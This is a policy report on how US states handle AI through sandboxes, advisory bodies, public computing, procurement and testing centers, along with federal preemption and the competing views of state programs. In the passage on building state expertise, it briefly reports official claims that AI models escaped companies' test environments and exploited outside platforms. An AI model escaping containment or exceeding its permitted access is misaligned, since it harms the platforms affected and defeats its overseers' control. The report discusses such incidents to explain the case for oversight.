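# What US state governments do about AI besides regulating it

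## What states do about AI besides writing rules

Utah is letting the healthcare company Doctronic test an AI system that renews patients' prescriptions, which the state's medical practice rules ordinarily allow only licensed professionals to do. The trial runs under a state program that temporarily relaxes those rules, according to *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory.

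State governments employ people, own universities, hand out money and buy software, and since 2024 many have applied these ordinary powers to AI. Most public argument about the states and AI, however, concerns laws that control what companies do. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 109 state AI laws enacted that year by July 1, and another 28 on data centers, despite efforts in Washington to slow the states down. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes governments abroad that also invest in their own computing, data and talent alongside whatever rules they make.

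### Five powers

State programs are easiest to tell apart by the power the state uses. It can relax its own rules, give or gather advice, spend money, buy AI systems, or test them itself.

A state can relax some legal rules for a company through a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets the company test a product under supervision for a limited time. Utah created one in March 2024 with its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act. According to ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA*, the act set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce and put it in charge of a "learning laboratory." The laboratory is a program for studying AI with companies and researchers in order to recommend laws, and it includes the sandbox. A company that enters the sandbox signs a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that specifies the safeguards it must keep and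 the legal relief it gets.

Setting up advisory bodies is the cheapest and most common step states take on AI besides writing rules. On September 22, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed an order creating an AI Cabinet of experts from law, ethics, academia and other fields. According to the announcement, reproduced in Miller (2026), *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards*, the cabinet will advise state government on AI-related incidents, safeguards for public infrastructure, and what else Illinois might do. Some smaller states have gone no further than seeking advice. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* describes their bills as mostly symbolic or exploratory, setting up task forces or study commissions where other states impose rules. AI policy offices, such as Utah's, are more permanent state bodies that study AI, advise lawmakers and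 sometimes make agreements with companies.

State spending on AI includes grants, tax breaks and public computing, which is computing power that government owns or pays for and offers to researchers or other public-interest users. In New York, a group of universities and research institutes shares a computing center called Empire AI. The project began in April 2024, according to Pipe Dream, the student newspaper at Binghamton University, and Governor Kathy Hochul launched it that October. *Hochul launches Empire AI initiative to drive groundbreaking research in New York* (2024) reported that the reasons were largely economic (jobs, start-ups and New York's place as a leader in AI) but also included ethics and public benefit. The seven founding members included the state and city university systems and private universities such as Columbia and Cornell, and in 2026 Hochul proposed a new machine,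 Empire AI Beta, that would run at 11 times the former scale, according to the State University of New York.

State agencies are also large customers for software and can set terms for what they buy. On March 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state's administration to make sure that its purchase and use of AI protect civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, according to the state's later *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

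Testing AI systems is the newest of these activities. On November 10, 2026, New York Governor Hochul opened the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, where more than 80 researchers are to evaluate advanced AI systems on Empire AI's computers, as Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* reported. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) listed questions including whether a system is secure, whether people can manipulate it, and whether it can produce dangerous results. The center will study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, among other systems. So far the tests are an announced plan, and *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) quoted the governor's office as describing them as "independent."

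California is pursuing the same goal indirectly. In September 2026 it passed a law under which the state certifies private organizations to do independent verification, meaning they check the safety claims of companies that do not control them. The state evaluates these organizations but does not examine the models itself.

### How many states do this

At least 46 states have someone in charge of directing AI, and 25 have an official with AI in the job title, according to the most recent count, which the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) reported on November 17, 2026. NASCIO represents the heads of state technology departments. In 2023, fewer than 20 percent of states had a chief AI officer or anything similar.

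The officials counted in those figures work on how government uses AI, so the figures don't amount to 46 AI policy offices. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that the job mostly involves writing policies for state agencies, reviewing the uses of AI that agencies propose, and training employees. State technology chiefs created most of the posts by directive, without a law or a governor's order. Probably few of these officials deal with companies and recommend legislation, as Utah's office does.

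Task forces are nearly as widespread. In NASCIO's 2025 survey, 82 percent of responding state technology chiefs said their states had created advisory committees or task forces as part of their work on generative AI (NASCIO 2026).

Few states have AI sandboxes. ETO listed three, Utah, Texas and Delaware, in an account written after March 2026. The evidence for Utah and Texas is firm, but Delaware's inclusion is doubtful because *Testing the Future of AI*, a review by the law firm Manatt that runs to January 2026, describes only an instruction to draft sandbox legislation there.

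### Where regulation begins

Regulation here means a legal duty that applies to a company whether or not it wants anything from the state. California, New York and Illinois impose such duties on developers of frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The five powers create obligations only for companies that choose to deal with the state. A firm takes on obligations to Utah's AI office if it applies to the sandbox, and to California's purchasing officials if it wants to sell to the state. The practical effects can extend beyond these legal obligations, though. When a customer as large as California sets a condition, a supplier may find it easier to change the product for everyone.

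Two cases are partly regulation. One is New York's oversight office for frontier AI, which resembles an AI policy office but was created by the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the same law that sets the developers' duties that the office oversees. If Congress or a court removed those duties, New York could keep the office and its staff, but they would have very little to do. The staff is small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the first full-time hire on September 21, 2026, a little over three months before the law's requirements take effect in January 2027.

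A sandbox is partly a form of regulation, since it consists of exceptions to rules. In Texas, a participant can test an AI system without the license or authorization normally required, and the attorney general cannot pursue it for breaking a rule that the sandbox has waived. A sandbox is therefore useful only where there is a rule to waive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* argues that health care has many outdated rules, that legislatures are slow to change them, and that a sandbox lets a state try out a change before it rewrites a statute. Someone who doubts that a particular rule is outdated could still accept sandboxes as a way to test changes.

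The rules that a state waives need not be about AI. Doctronic's trial, for example, departs from ordinary medical practice law. A state cannot waive another government's rules, and applicants in Texas have to prove that they comply with federal AI law. Utah's 2024 act, the best-known example of a state choosing experiment over regulation, also regulates AI. It requires companies to disclose their use of AI in certain dealings with consumers, and a company that breaks consumer protection law cannot use the AI's role as a defense.

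### Safety capacity

Safety is a stated purpose of many of these programs. To judge whether a program serves that purpose, this report uses safety capacity, a state's ability to find and reduce AI risks, rather than governors' announcements. Safety capacity has four parts: skilled staff, access to AI systems, independence from the firms studied, and power to act on findings.

Skilled staff come first because a test result means little to someone who cannot tell a good test from a bad one. Asking a model a few alarming questions and getting refusals shows almost nothing about what it can do for a determined user. Finding out takes people who can build hard tests and, for some risks, people who know biology or computer security. States struggle to staff much easier work. NASCIO's 2026 survey drew answers from 33 states and territories, and the respondents' main task is to supervise their state's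 own software. Of these respondents, 75 percent called insufficient staffing one of their biggest challenges, and 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget.

Those staff then need access to the models they study. Anybody can pay to question a released model, but it usually has filters, so if it fails to give a dangerous answer, the tester cannot be sure whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer. To find out, the tester needs a version with the filters off, preferably before release, and the developer's records of tests and incidents. Only the developer can supply these. Large-scale testing also takes a lot of computing power, which a public facility such as Empire AI can help provide.

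Independence matters because a company has an interest in what an examiner finds. If the company pays or picks the examiner, or can withdraw access after a bad report, it can influence the result even if no one lies. For this reason, California's new law on verification organizations sets independence standards for AI auditors. The Binghamton center's two announced contributions are $25 million from SUNY and $30 million from Thomas Secunda, a cofounder of the financial data company Bloomberg L.P. Neither contributor is a developer of frontier models.

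States can also have their own reasons to go easy on AI companies. Newsom's September 2026 order on AI oversight opens by praising California as the home of 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies before turning to the risks. That doesn't prove how California will treat those companies, but the order expresses both an interest in the industry and a concern about its risks.

Finally, somebody has to be able to act on what the testers find, by publishing it, demanding a repair, refusing to buy the product, ending a trial or going to court. Utah's office can remove a company from the sandbox at any time, but this gives it no power over companies outside the sandbox. Illinois's AI Cabinet can make recommendations. In New York, the attorney general's new AI unit will enforce state AI laws and investigate harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee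 AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Many state AI officials lack such authority even within their own governments. Of NASCIO's respondents, 44 percent can set statewide AI policy independently, and just over half can enforce it.

More of one part does not make up for the lack of another. Eighty scientists without access to unreleased models are still outsiders, however good they are, and an enforcement unit without technical staff has to rely on the company's account of what went wrong. Different bodies can hold the four parts, however. New York now has researchers in Binghamton, an oversight office and a unit of prosecutors, which together might cover all four if findings reach the people who can use them.

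The test is demanding and measures only one thing. A program that fails it can be a good way to support university research or to find out whether a licensing rule is still useful. Narrow products also take less to supervise. A state can supervise an AI that renews prescriptions by having doctors and pharmacists check its decisions, without a laboratory that can examine a frontier model.

### Preemption

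The federal government can undo some of what states do. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it or falls in a field Congress has reserved for itself. Lawyers call this preemption.

In express preemption, a federal statute bars states from legislating on some matter. The federal medical device law, for instance, bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. In implied preemption, the statute has no such provision, but a court infers that federal law overrides state law because Congress has regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, because a company could not obey both laws, or because the state law would obstruct Congress's purpose. The inference can depend on a state's reasons for its law. In a 1983 case, the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate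 the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but it let California halt the construction of new ones because California's stated concern was cost.

How far a federal law preempts state law depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require more, and many do. The federal medical device law works as a ceiling, so states may not go beyond it. A federal AI law that set a floor would leave stricter state laws in force, while one that set a ceiling would cancel them even if the federal standard were weak. Most preemptive statutes also have a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law they leave in force. For programs like those described here, the wording of that clause can matter more than the main preemption rule.

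Cooley's *State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House published a framework urging Congress to preempt certain state AI laws, particularly those it thinks risk stifling innovation. A president cannot preempt state law without authority from Congress. By April the push for a single national standard had stalled, according to PYMNTS (2026), and Utah congressman Mike Kennedy was offering his state's sandbox to Congress as a model.

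Attaching conditions to federal money is different from preemption, though people often confuse the two. In 1984 Congress decided to withhold part of the highway money due to any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol, but a state could still keep its lower drinking age if it gave up that money. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1987, but in 2012 it held that threatening to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid funding was coercive. The White House has also tied part of the federal broadband grants that states receive through the BEAD program to their AI laws.

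A company sued under a state AI law can win by showing that federal law preempts that law. But if the state has only lost a grant because of the law, the law is still valid and the company has to obey it. The legislature then decides whether keeping the law is worth losing the money.

### Chronology, 2024 to November 2026

- **March 2024:** Utah enacts its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, creating its AI policy office and learning laboratory.
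- **April 2024:** New York begins the Empire AI computing project; Hochul launches it in October.
- **March 2025:** Utah amends its act and extends its expiry date to July 1, 2027.
- **June 2025:** Texas enacts the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which includes a sandbox.
- **September 2025:** California enacts Senate Bill 53, its law on frontier models.
- **December 2025:** President Trump signs an order against state AI laws that includes the condition on BEAD funds, and Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
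- **January 2026:** Utah and Doctronic announce the prescription trial, and Hochul announces the Binghamton center.
- **March 2026:** The White House asks Congress to preempt certain state AI laws, and Newsom signs his order on AI purchasing.
- **Summer 2026:** Illinois becomes the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers.
- **September 18, 2026:** Newsom orders faster independent oversight and work toward an AI "kill switch," which his office announced in *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026).
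- **September 21, 2026:** Hochul announces the first full-time hire at New York's oversight office.
- **September 22, 2026:** Pritzker creates the Illinois AI Cabinet, and Maryland's governor publishes AI principles, in the Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Governor Moore Outlines AI Framework to Protect Marylanders* (2026).
- **November 10, 2026:** Hochul opens the testing center at Binghamton.
- **November 17, 2026:** NASCIO reports that at least 46 states have someone directing AI.
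- **November 18, 2026:** New York's attorney general creates an AI unit, and Newsom's office announces California's next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

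## Four views of what state AI programs are for

Officials, companies and critics disagree about why a state should have AI programs. Utah's leaders want the state to learn from companies' products before it writes rules for them. The governors of New York and California want experts who can check what AI companies say about their own models. Some critics think the programs mostly help the industry, despite what governors say about safety. The White House, some members of Congress and many AI companies want a single national standard for AI development, with states free to use and promote the technology.

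One person can hold more than one of these views. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, oversees the country's best-known trial program, and in September 2026 he also asked Congress to set guardrails for advanced models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*.

### Learning by supervised trial

The case for trials starts from the risk that governments will act too early or too late on a new technology. In *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence*, Cox and Busse (2025) warn that premature or overly broad rules "can choke off promising innovation." (Margaret Busse directs Utah's Department of Commerce, which includes the AI policy office.) Cox and Busse also blame early inaction on social media for lasting harm, from invasive data collection to algorithms that worsened young people's mental health. In Government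 Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*, Zach Boyd, who runs the office, draws the same lesson from social media, which he says spread so widely that it is now hard to regulate.

A legislature that wants to avoid both mistakes has to learn early what a product does, and Utah's officials think it can't learn enough from hearings and reports. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists "Observe and Learn" as the office's first objective, because "we can't regulate what we don't understand." Some facts can't be known until people use the product. For example, nobody can find out how patients fare with an AI that renews prescriptions while the law forbids it to renew any. Passing a new statute also takes time. Boyd said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026) that he wanted companies to be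 able to proceed without waiting "years and years for the government to figure itself out." In the officials' view, the state should let a few companies try their products under conditions it sets, study what happens, and then decide whether to change the law for everyone.

This method can answer questions like the one in a Utah dental trial. Boyd's office has allowed Dentacor, a company that treats poor patients, to test whether licensed dental hygienists can make certain diagnoses with an AI tool that reads X-rays. Boyd's hypothesis is that no dentist has to look if the hygienist and the tool agree. The state can test this by having a dentist check the same X-rays later and count the disagreements, and a wrong diagnosis affects one patient at a time.

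The argument also requires that the trial be reasonably safe. Empey (2025) testified to a Kansas Senate committee for the Libertas Institute, a Utah think tank that promotes sandboxes in other states. According to the testimony, officials turn away ideas that would obviously harm consumers, they can expel a company that acts in bad faith, and people who suffer harm can still sue. Empey also raised fairness, since a large company can pay lawyers and lobbyists to get an outdated rule changed, while a small one often can't. Empey added that some small companies that approached a sandbox learned from its staff that they needed no waiver.

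Free-market institutes have taken up the argument, often emphasizing old rules more than learning. Writing for the James Madison Institute in Florida, Loesel (2025) says in *Putting Our AI Regulations to the Test* that developers work under rules "built for a bygone era," when software was static. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, based model legislation on Utah's approach, according to Pluribus News' *Q&A*. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored the state's AI law and its sandbox, hoped to write "a blueprint for responsible AI use," according to Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmaker Proposes Measure to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Development*. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149* praised the sandbox alongside regulatory certainty and protection from expensive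 lawsuits, benefits that a state could give companies without learning anything.

The first study by Utah's AI policy office, on AI and mental health, recommended legal protection for developers who follow best practices, guidance for therapists, and limits on selling users' data and aiming advertisements at them. The legislature unanimously turned these recommendations into a statute, HB 452. This is good evidence that an AI policy office can turn study into law, but weaker evidence for relaxing rules. Cox and Busse credit the recommendations to consultation with hundreds of people, which a state could do without a sandbox. When Government Technology looked at the office's first year, the office's website listed one agreement, with ElizaChat, a company that makes an AI tool for teenagers' mental health, though Boyd said the data ElizaChat shared had taught his staff a lot.

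The best reply accepts most of this but argues that trials suit only some kinds of AI. Trial and error works when the errors are small and officials can see them. A state can monitor a dental tool, but not a frontier model that a company is still testing internally, and trial and error is not a reasonable way to learn how much damage such a model could do.

Boyd's advice to lawmakers supports this reply. KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?* reports that Boyd told legislators at a September 2026 hearing that his office did not recommend an "extinction threat plan" because AI did not yet have the capabilities that would call for one. When Representative Ken Ivory asked why he wasn't more worried, Boyd answered that recent hacking by AI agents had involved models the public could not use, and that nobody knew whether companies had disclosed all the problems. He suggested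 that lawmakers consider requiring companies to report their models' capabilities and protecting whistleblowers. Both measures would impose legal duties on companies that have not asked Utah for anything, so the head of the country's leading sandbox is suggesting ordinary regulation for frontier risk.

Another limit is the small number of trials. Empey counted about forty participants across the fifteen states that had sandboxes of any kind in March 2025, though many of the programs were new. Most of the sandboxes were for insurance, financial or similar products. Forty companies can show that particular rules are out of date, but fifteen legislatures can't learn much about AI from them.

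### Building the state's own expertise

Newsom and Hochul start from AI companies' conflict of interest. A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to conclude that the model is safe, and it also holds most of the evidence about its safety. In the November release from the Governor of California, Newsom accused President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse." Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January 2027, said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" (Governor of California, *What they are saying*, 2026). Becerra wants trust to come from verification rather than "pinky promises."

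People who hold this view also argue that nobody else is doing the checking. Most would be happy for the federal government to do it, but Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models. When Hochul announced the Binghamton testing program on November 10, 2026, her office said that New York was leading "while the federal government fails to act," as quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). Newsom's office adds that waiting has become riskier. It cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped companies' test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, and the prospect that companies will use AI to develop its successors.

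A state also needs the means to check AI companies. New York has universities and a public computing center. According to Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026), Hochul said that the Binghamton researchers would have more computing power than anyone outside the private sector. California is home to many AI companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned from a group of academics, calls the state "the epicenter of global AI innovation" and argues that it should both support the technology and address its risks. If companies can't be trusted to check themselves and Washington won't do it, a large state that can do so should check them.

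Hochul and Newsom would do this in different ways. New York is gathering scientists at a public university. California would set minimum standards and have private verification organizations check whether companies meet them. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored California's bill on these organizations, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Using private verifiers lets a state avoid competing directly with AI companies for scarce staff, but the state must still know enough to judge the verifiers.

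Newsom's advisers have argued more for building institutions than for any particular test. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, called independent verification, auditing and mandatory transparency "durable institutional mechanisms" that can govern a technology while it changes. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI, called the need for independent oversight urgent. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the federal AI Safety Institute, hoped the work would "accelerate the scientific practice of AI testing and evaluation." Reich's remark implies that methods for testing AI need further development, so a state that hires evaluators today is also paying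 for research into how to evaluate.

The strongest objection is probably that expertise doesn't give a state access to a company's laboratory. Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, developers must send the state their safety frameworks, and Hell Gate reports that the center's researchers will help assess them. So the center's access to those documents depends on a regulation that Congress could remove.

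Governors who want to check the industry also want it to grow, which worries critics as much as access does. Hell Gate describes New York's position as an "uneasy honeytrap dynamic." At an event for Empire AI in 2024, Hochul said, "Whoever dominates the AI industry will dominate the next chapter of history," according to Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence*. SUNY (2026) presented the new Binghamton center as a way to make AI trustworthy and to strengthen New York's position as a national leader in AI innovation.

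Hochul's record on the RAISE Act is mixed in the same way. She proposed replacing the bill's entire text with that of a weaker California law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators then negotiated some stricter provisions back in. She softened the bill, but the final law still went further than California's. California has not settled who pays the verifiers or who chooses them, and the verifiers' independence depends on both decisions. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised Newsom's November report but noted that it left both to the legislature.

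### Serving the industry

Utah's AI office promises companies relief from rules, and its critics argue that this is its purpose, starting with what the law tells officials to do. The statute (Utah Legislature, 2024) has the office consult "businesses and other stakeholders" about regulatory proposals. When the office opened, its laboratory was to find places where better policy could help AI companies "overcome regulatory burdens" while protecting the public, according to StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab*. The office also says that Utah must show "collaborative regulatory reform" to attract innovative companies. In Texas, the AI law set up a council whose tasks include finding laws that impede AI innovation, according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*.

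The critics also compare what companies and the state get. In the Texas sandbox, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Lone Star AI*, a company gets 36 months of legal relief, which protects it from state agencies as well as the attorney general. The state gets reports that the company writes. Some companies also see a chance to influence policy. When Utah's office opened, someone from a company working on AI for mental health told TechBuzz News (2024) that the more the company showed the government, "the better opportunity we have to shape policy."

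A sandbox also tends to produce one-sided evidence. Companies apply when a rule gets in their way rather than to show that a protection is missing. An office that learned only from its applicants would hear many good reasons to relax the law and few to tighten it, even if everyone were honest. Critics therefore conclude that the programs mainly serve industry, while patients and consumers bear the risk.

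Doctors have pressed the point about evidence as hard as any group in this debate. In June 2026 the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, wrote to Utah's Medical Licensing Board about the Doctronic trial. It said that high agreement between the AI and reviewing doctors is not enough to show that the AI is safe to work alone. Agreement is an average, so a system can agree with doctors on the easy cases and still miss the one patient whose refill request is a sign of worsening illness. The College asked for independently validated evidence before the state allows renewals without a doctor's approval, and for clarity about who is responsible if a patient is harmed. It welcomed Utah's willingness to experiment and did not accuse the state of working for the industry. The College's members have a professional interest in keeping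 doctors involved, but that doesn't weaken the statistical point.

Others have made parts of the case. When 40 residents discussed AI policy at a citizens' assembly in Utah in September 2026, one participant advised politicians to "Learn from experts, not from lobbyists," according to KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026). Another did not want decisions rushed because of a race with China. The law firm Goodwin (2025), describing the Texas law rather than attacking it, wrote that after Republicans won control of Washington in November 2024, the bill went "in for repairs" and came out more accommodating of technology and less focused on risk. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has used the phrase "heavy on promotion" about the White House's AI plan, not any state's program.

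Utah and Texas have a fair answer to some of this criticism. The location of Utah's AI office in the Department of Commerce is weaker evidence of its purpose than it seems, because the department also licenses professionals and enforces consumer protection law. The sandbox waivers are also narrower than the name suggests. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out that Texas's core prohibitions on harmful AI still apply to companies in its sandbox, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that Doctronic must still obey health privacy and cybersecurity law. Most important, Utah has also tightened rules. HB 452 restricts what companies can do with the data of mental health chatbot users, and according to Cox and Busse, both consumer advocates and libertarian groups supported it.

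The sandbox's defenders also answer the complaint about industry influence by pointing to the influence of incumbents. The Foundation for American Innovation says that a broad waiver power lets an office get past incumbent interest groups, which find it easier to block reforms one at a time. In health care, these groups are largely the professions whose permission the ordinary rules require. Whether a reader sides with the College or the Foundation will depend on whether they think licensing rules protect patients or mostly protect doctors' incomes. The Foundation concedes that agreements with individual companies risk preferential treatment, and it would prefer to move eventually to waivers open to any company that meets a performance standard.

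Official statements won't settle the matter, because everybody promises both innovation and safety. Cox and Busse write that "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety," and Nick Maduros, who heads California's Government Operations Agency, said nearly the same in the November release about much stricter proposals. Cases in which the two goals conflicted would be better evidence. An office that ended a trial against a company's wishes, or recommended a rule that its own participants opposed, would partly refute the critics.

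### One national standard

Supporters of a national standard argue that a developer trains a frontier model once and then offers it in every state, so a California rule on testing that model affects people in Ohio, who did not elect California's legislators. If several large states set different rules, a developer could have to satisfy all of them at once. People who worry about competition with China add that the resulting delay would help Chinese developers. Dan McCay, a Utah state senator, raised that fear at the September hearing and pointed out that companies already face legal consequences if their technology causes harm.

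The White House and its allies therefore conclude that the federal government should set developers' obligations to the public and keep them light. The White House's March 2026 framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas has proposed a strategy that the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* calls "light-touch." It includes a federal sandbox that would relax federal rules.

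States could still buy AI for their agencies, train people to use it, pay for research and remove their own outdated rules. A leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, gives a rough idea of which state powers federal law might limit. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would not affect state purchasing or general law.

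Utah already stays mostly on the permitted side of such a line. Cox and Busse say its office avoids mandates on "how AI systems are created and developed," and Pluribus News suggested in January 2026 that the state's light regulation might keep it clear of Trump's efforts to block state rules. Mike Kennedy, the Utah congressman who wants Congress to copy the sandbox, sees it as a policy both sides could accept, according to KSL's *Rep. Kennedy*. People can therefore consistently support both trials and a national standard, though this would be much harder for someone who wants New York to examine frontier models.

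AI companies often ask for a single standard too, but they don't all ask for a weak one. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported New York's RAISE Act, and Global Relay, which publishes compliance news, quotes one of the two as saying that a federal "single national safety standard" was still the best way to protect people. The White House's phrase describes a standard that is both uniform and light, but a uniform standard can also be strict, so the case for uniformity doesn't show that the rules should be light.

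No national standard exists. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, wrote in December 2025 that the president "does not have the authority" to eliminate state laws, and a year later the federal efforts to override them still consist of an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. If Congress blocked state rules without replacing them with equally strong ones, companies would have uniformity but the public would have less protection than before. Some Republicans are also pressing for federal rules. In September 2026, while Trump was calling concerns about AI a "HOAX," Utah Governor Cox asked for safety reports and whistleblower protection (Gehrke 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Senator John Curtis, also of Utah, wanted hearings with AI executives.

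Newsom proposes a compromise on preemption. He has urged Congress and the president to adopt California's framework or else treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling," according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who introduced the FRONTIER Act with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, also proposed a floor for the bill in November. A floor addresses the objection that preemption would lower protection, but developers would still have to meet any requirements California or New York added above it, so supporters of a single standard would not get much of what they want.

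States can also make their laws more alike without Congress. Hochul described the RAISE Act as building on California's law to create "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The rewriting that critics call watering down also spared developers some of the conflict between state laws that they complain about. The California report's experts similarly argued in 2025, when Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, that well-crafted state policies can "maintain critical pathways for federal action" that protects consumers to a comparable degree, according to Government Technology. State laws will stay aligned only while the large states agree, though. Newsom's November proposals, which include the power to shut down a model in an emergency, would take California well beyond New York's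 present law.

### Four questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and four questions would settle a good part of it.

1. Do trials teach the state something that it then uses? For Cox and Boyd, the sandbox is worth having because it leads to better law. The evidence to look for is a statute that legislators changed, or decided not to change, because of what a trial found. Results that went against the company would count for the most. If companies get their waivers and the law stays as it was, the critics are largely right about sandboxes.

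2. Can states judge advanced AI? Newsom and Hochul assume that a state can hire people good enough to find a flaw that a developer missed or hid, and can get them close enough to the models to do so. If it can't, the new centers and verifiers could do harm by making companies' claims look as though someone had checked them. Supporters of a national standard would then have a stronger case for putting the scarce experts in one place.

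3. Who gets the money? Grants, tax breaks and computing time can go to university researchers who study AI's risks or to companies that would have built their products anyway. The source of the money matters as well, especially if developers pay for verification. The claim that state programs mainly serve industry is easier to test on budgets than on speeches.

4. What would federal law remove? A law that only stopped states from regulating developers would leave Utah's sandbox and California's purchasing power mostly intact, and it would hurt New York's testers by cutting off the documents that developers must now send. The effect on each program depends on what Congress means by "developer" and on the savings clauses.

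## How a state AI sandbox works

What a state learns from a sandbox depends heavily on what it asks of the companies it admits. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) sets out who may take part and what the state may offer, but most of the detail is in the contracts that the state's AI policy office signs with each company. The best known is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title.

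### Getting into Utah's sandbox

Anyone who uses AI in Utah, or wants to, may apply. The product can be in any field the state regulates, though most trials so far have been in health care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes this to the state's heavy regulation of medicine and to rules that did little to anticipate what AI can now do.

An applicant has to show the office that it has:

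- the skill to run the technology responsibly;
- enough money to meet its obligations during the test;
- a product with "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh" the risks of relaxed enforcement;
- a plan for monitoring and reducing those risks;
- a test whose size and length suit the risks.

The condition about benefits is easy to meet, since a company only has to show that large benefits are possible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* tells the public that the likely benefits must outweigh the risks, which is stricter. The actual condition is worded loosely because nobody would need a trial if the benefits were already certain, but this leaves the quality of the screening up to the officials who do it.

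Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has built a fairly thorough process for health companies, which its *Regulatory Relief Process* describes in eight steps. After an informal conversation, the company submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages. If that goes well, it writes a second one, typically of 20 to 50 pages, on how the product works, what could go wrong and how the company would respond. The office reviews the second proposal, then sends it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience. The company also demonstrates the product or, as the office prefers, hands over a test version that officials can try to break at their own pace. The company and the office then negotiate a contract, which the office posts online with the second proposal, minus any trade secrets. The statute requires little of this, so a less careful office could drop much of it without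 asking the legislature.

The office can grant relief only if the head of the agency that normally enforces the rule also signs. For health trials, that is usually the director of the Division of Professional Licensing. Utah's medical licensing board has set up a working group that comments on proposals. According to the office's FAQ, the board has raised concerns about how the state supervises the prescription trials.

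### What a company gets

The state can cap a company's fines or give it time, called a cure period, to fix a violation before any penalty. It can also promise to take no action while the company follows negotiated rules, or exempt the company from a rule during the trial.

Utah requires a license to provide mental health therapy. The state's first agreement, signed with ElizaChat in December 2024, left that rule in force but gave the company a cure period for accidental violations. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* reports that if the app had a conversation that required a license, the company had 30 days to correct the problem. The company also needed a procedure for passing severe cases to a trusted adult.

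Doctronic received an exemption under which the division promises not to treat its AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice. The AI may renew only drugs on an approved list, which excludes controlled substances (drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because people misuse them). It may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose. Ordinary law still applies to Doctronic's other services.

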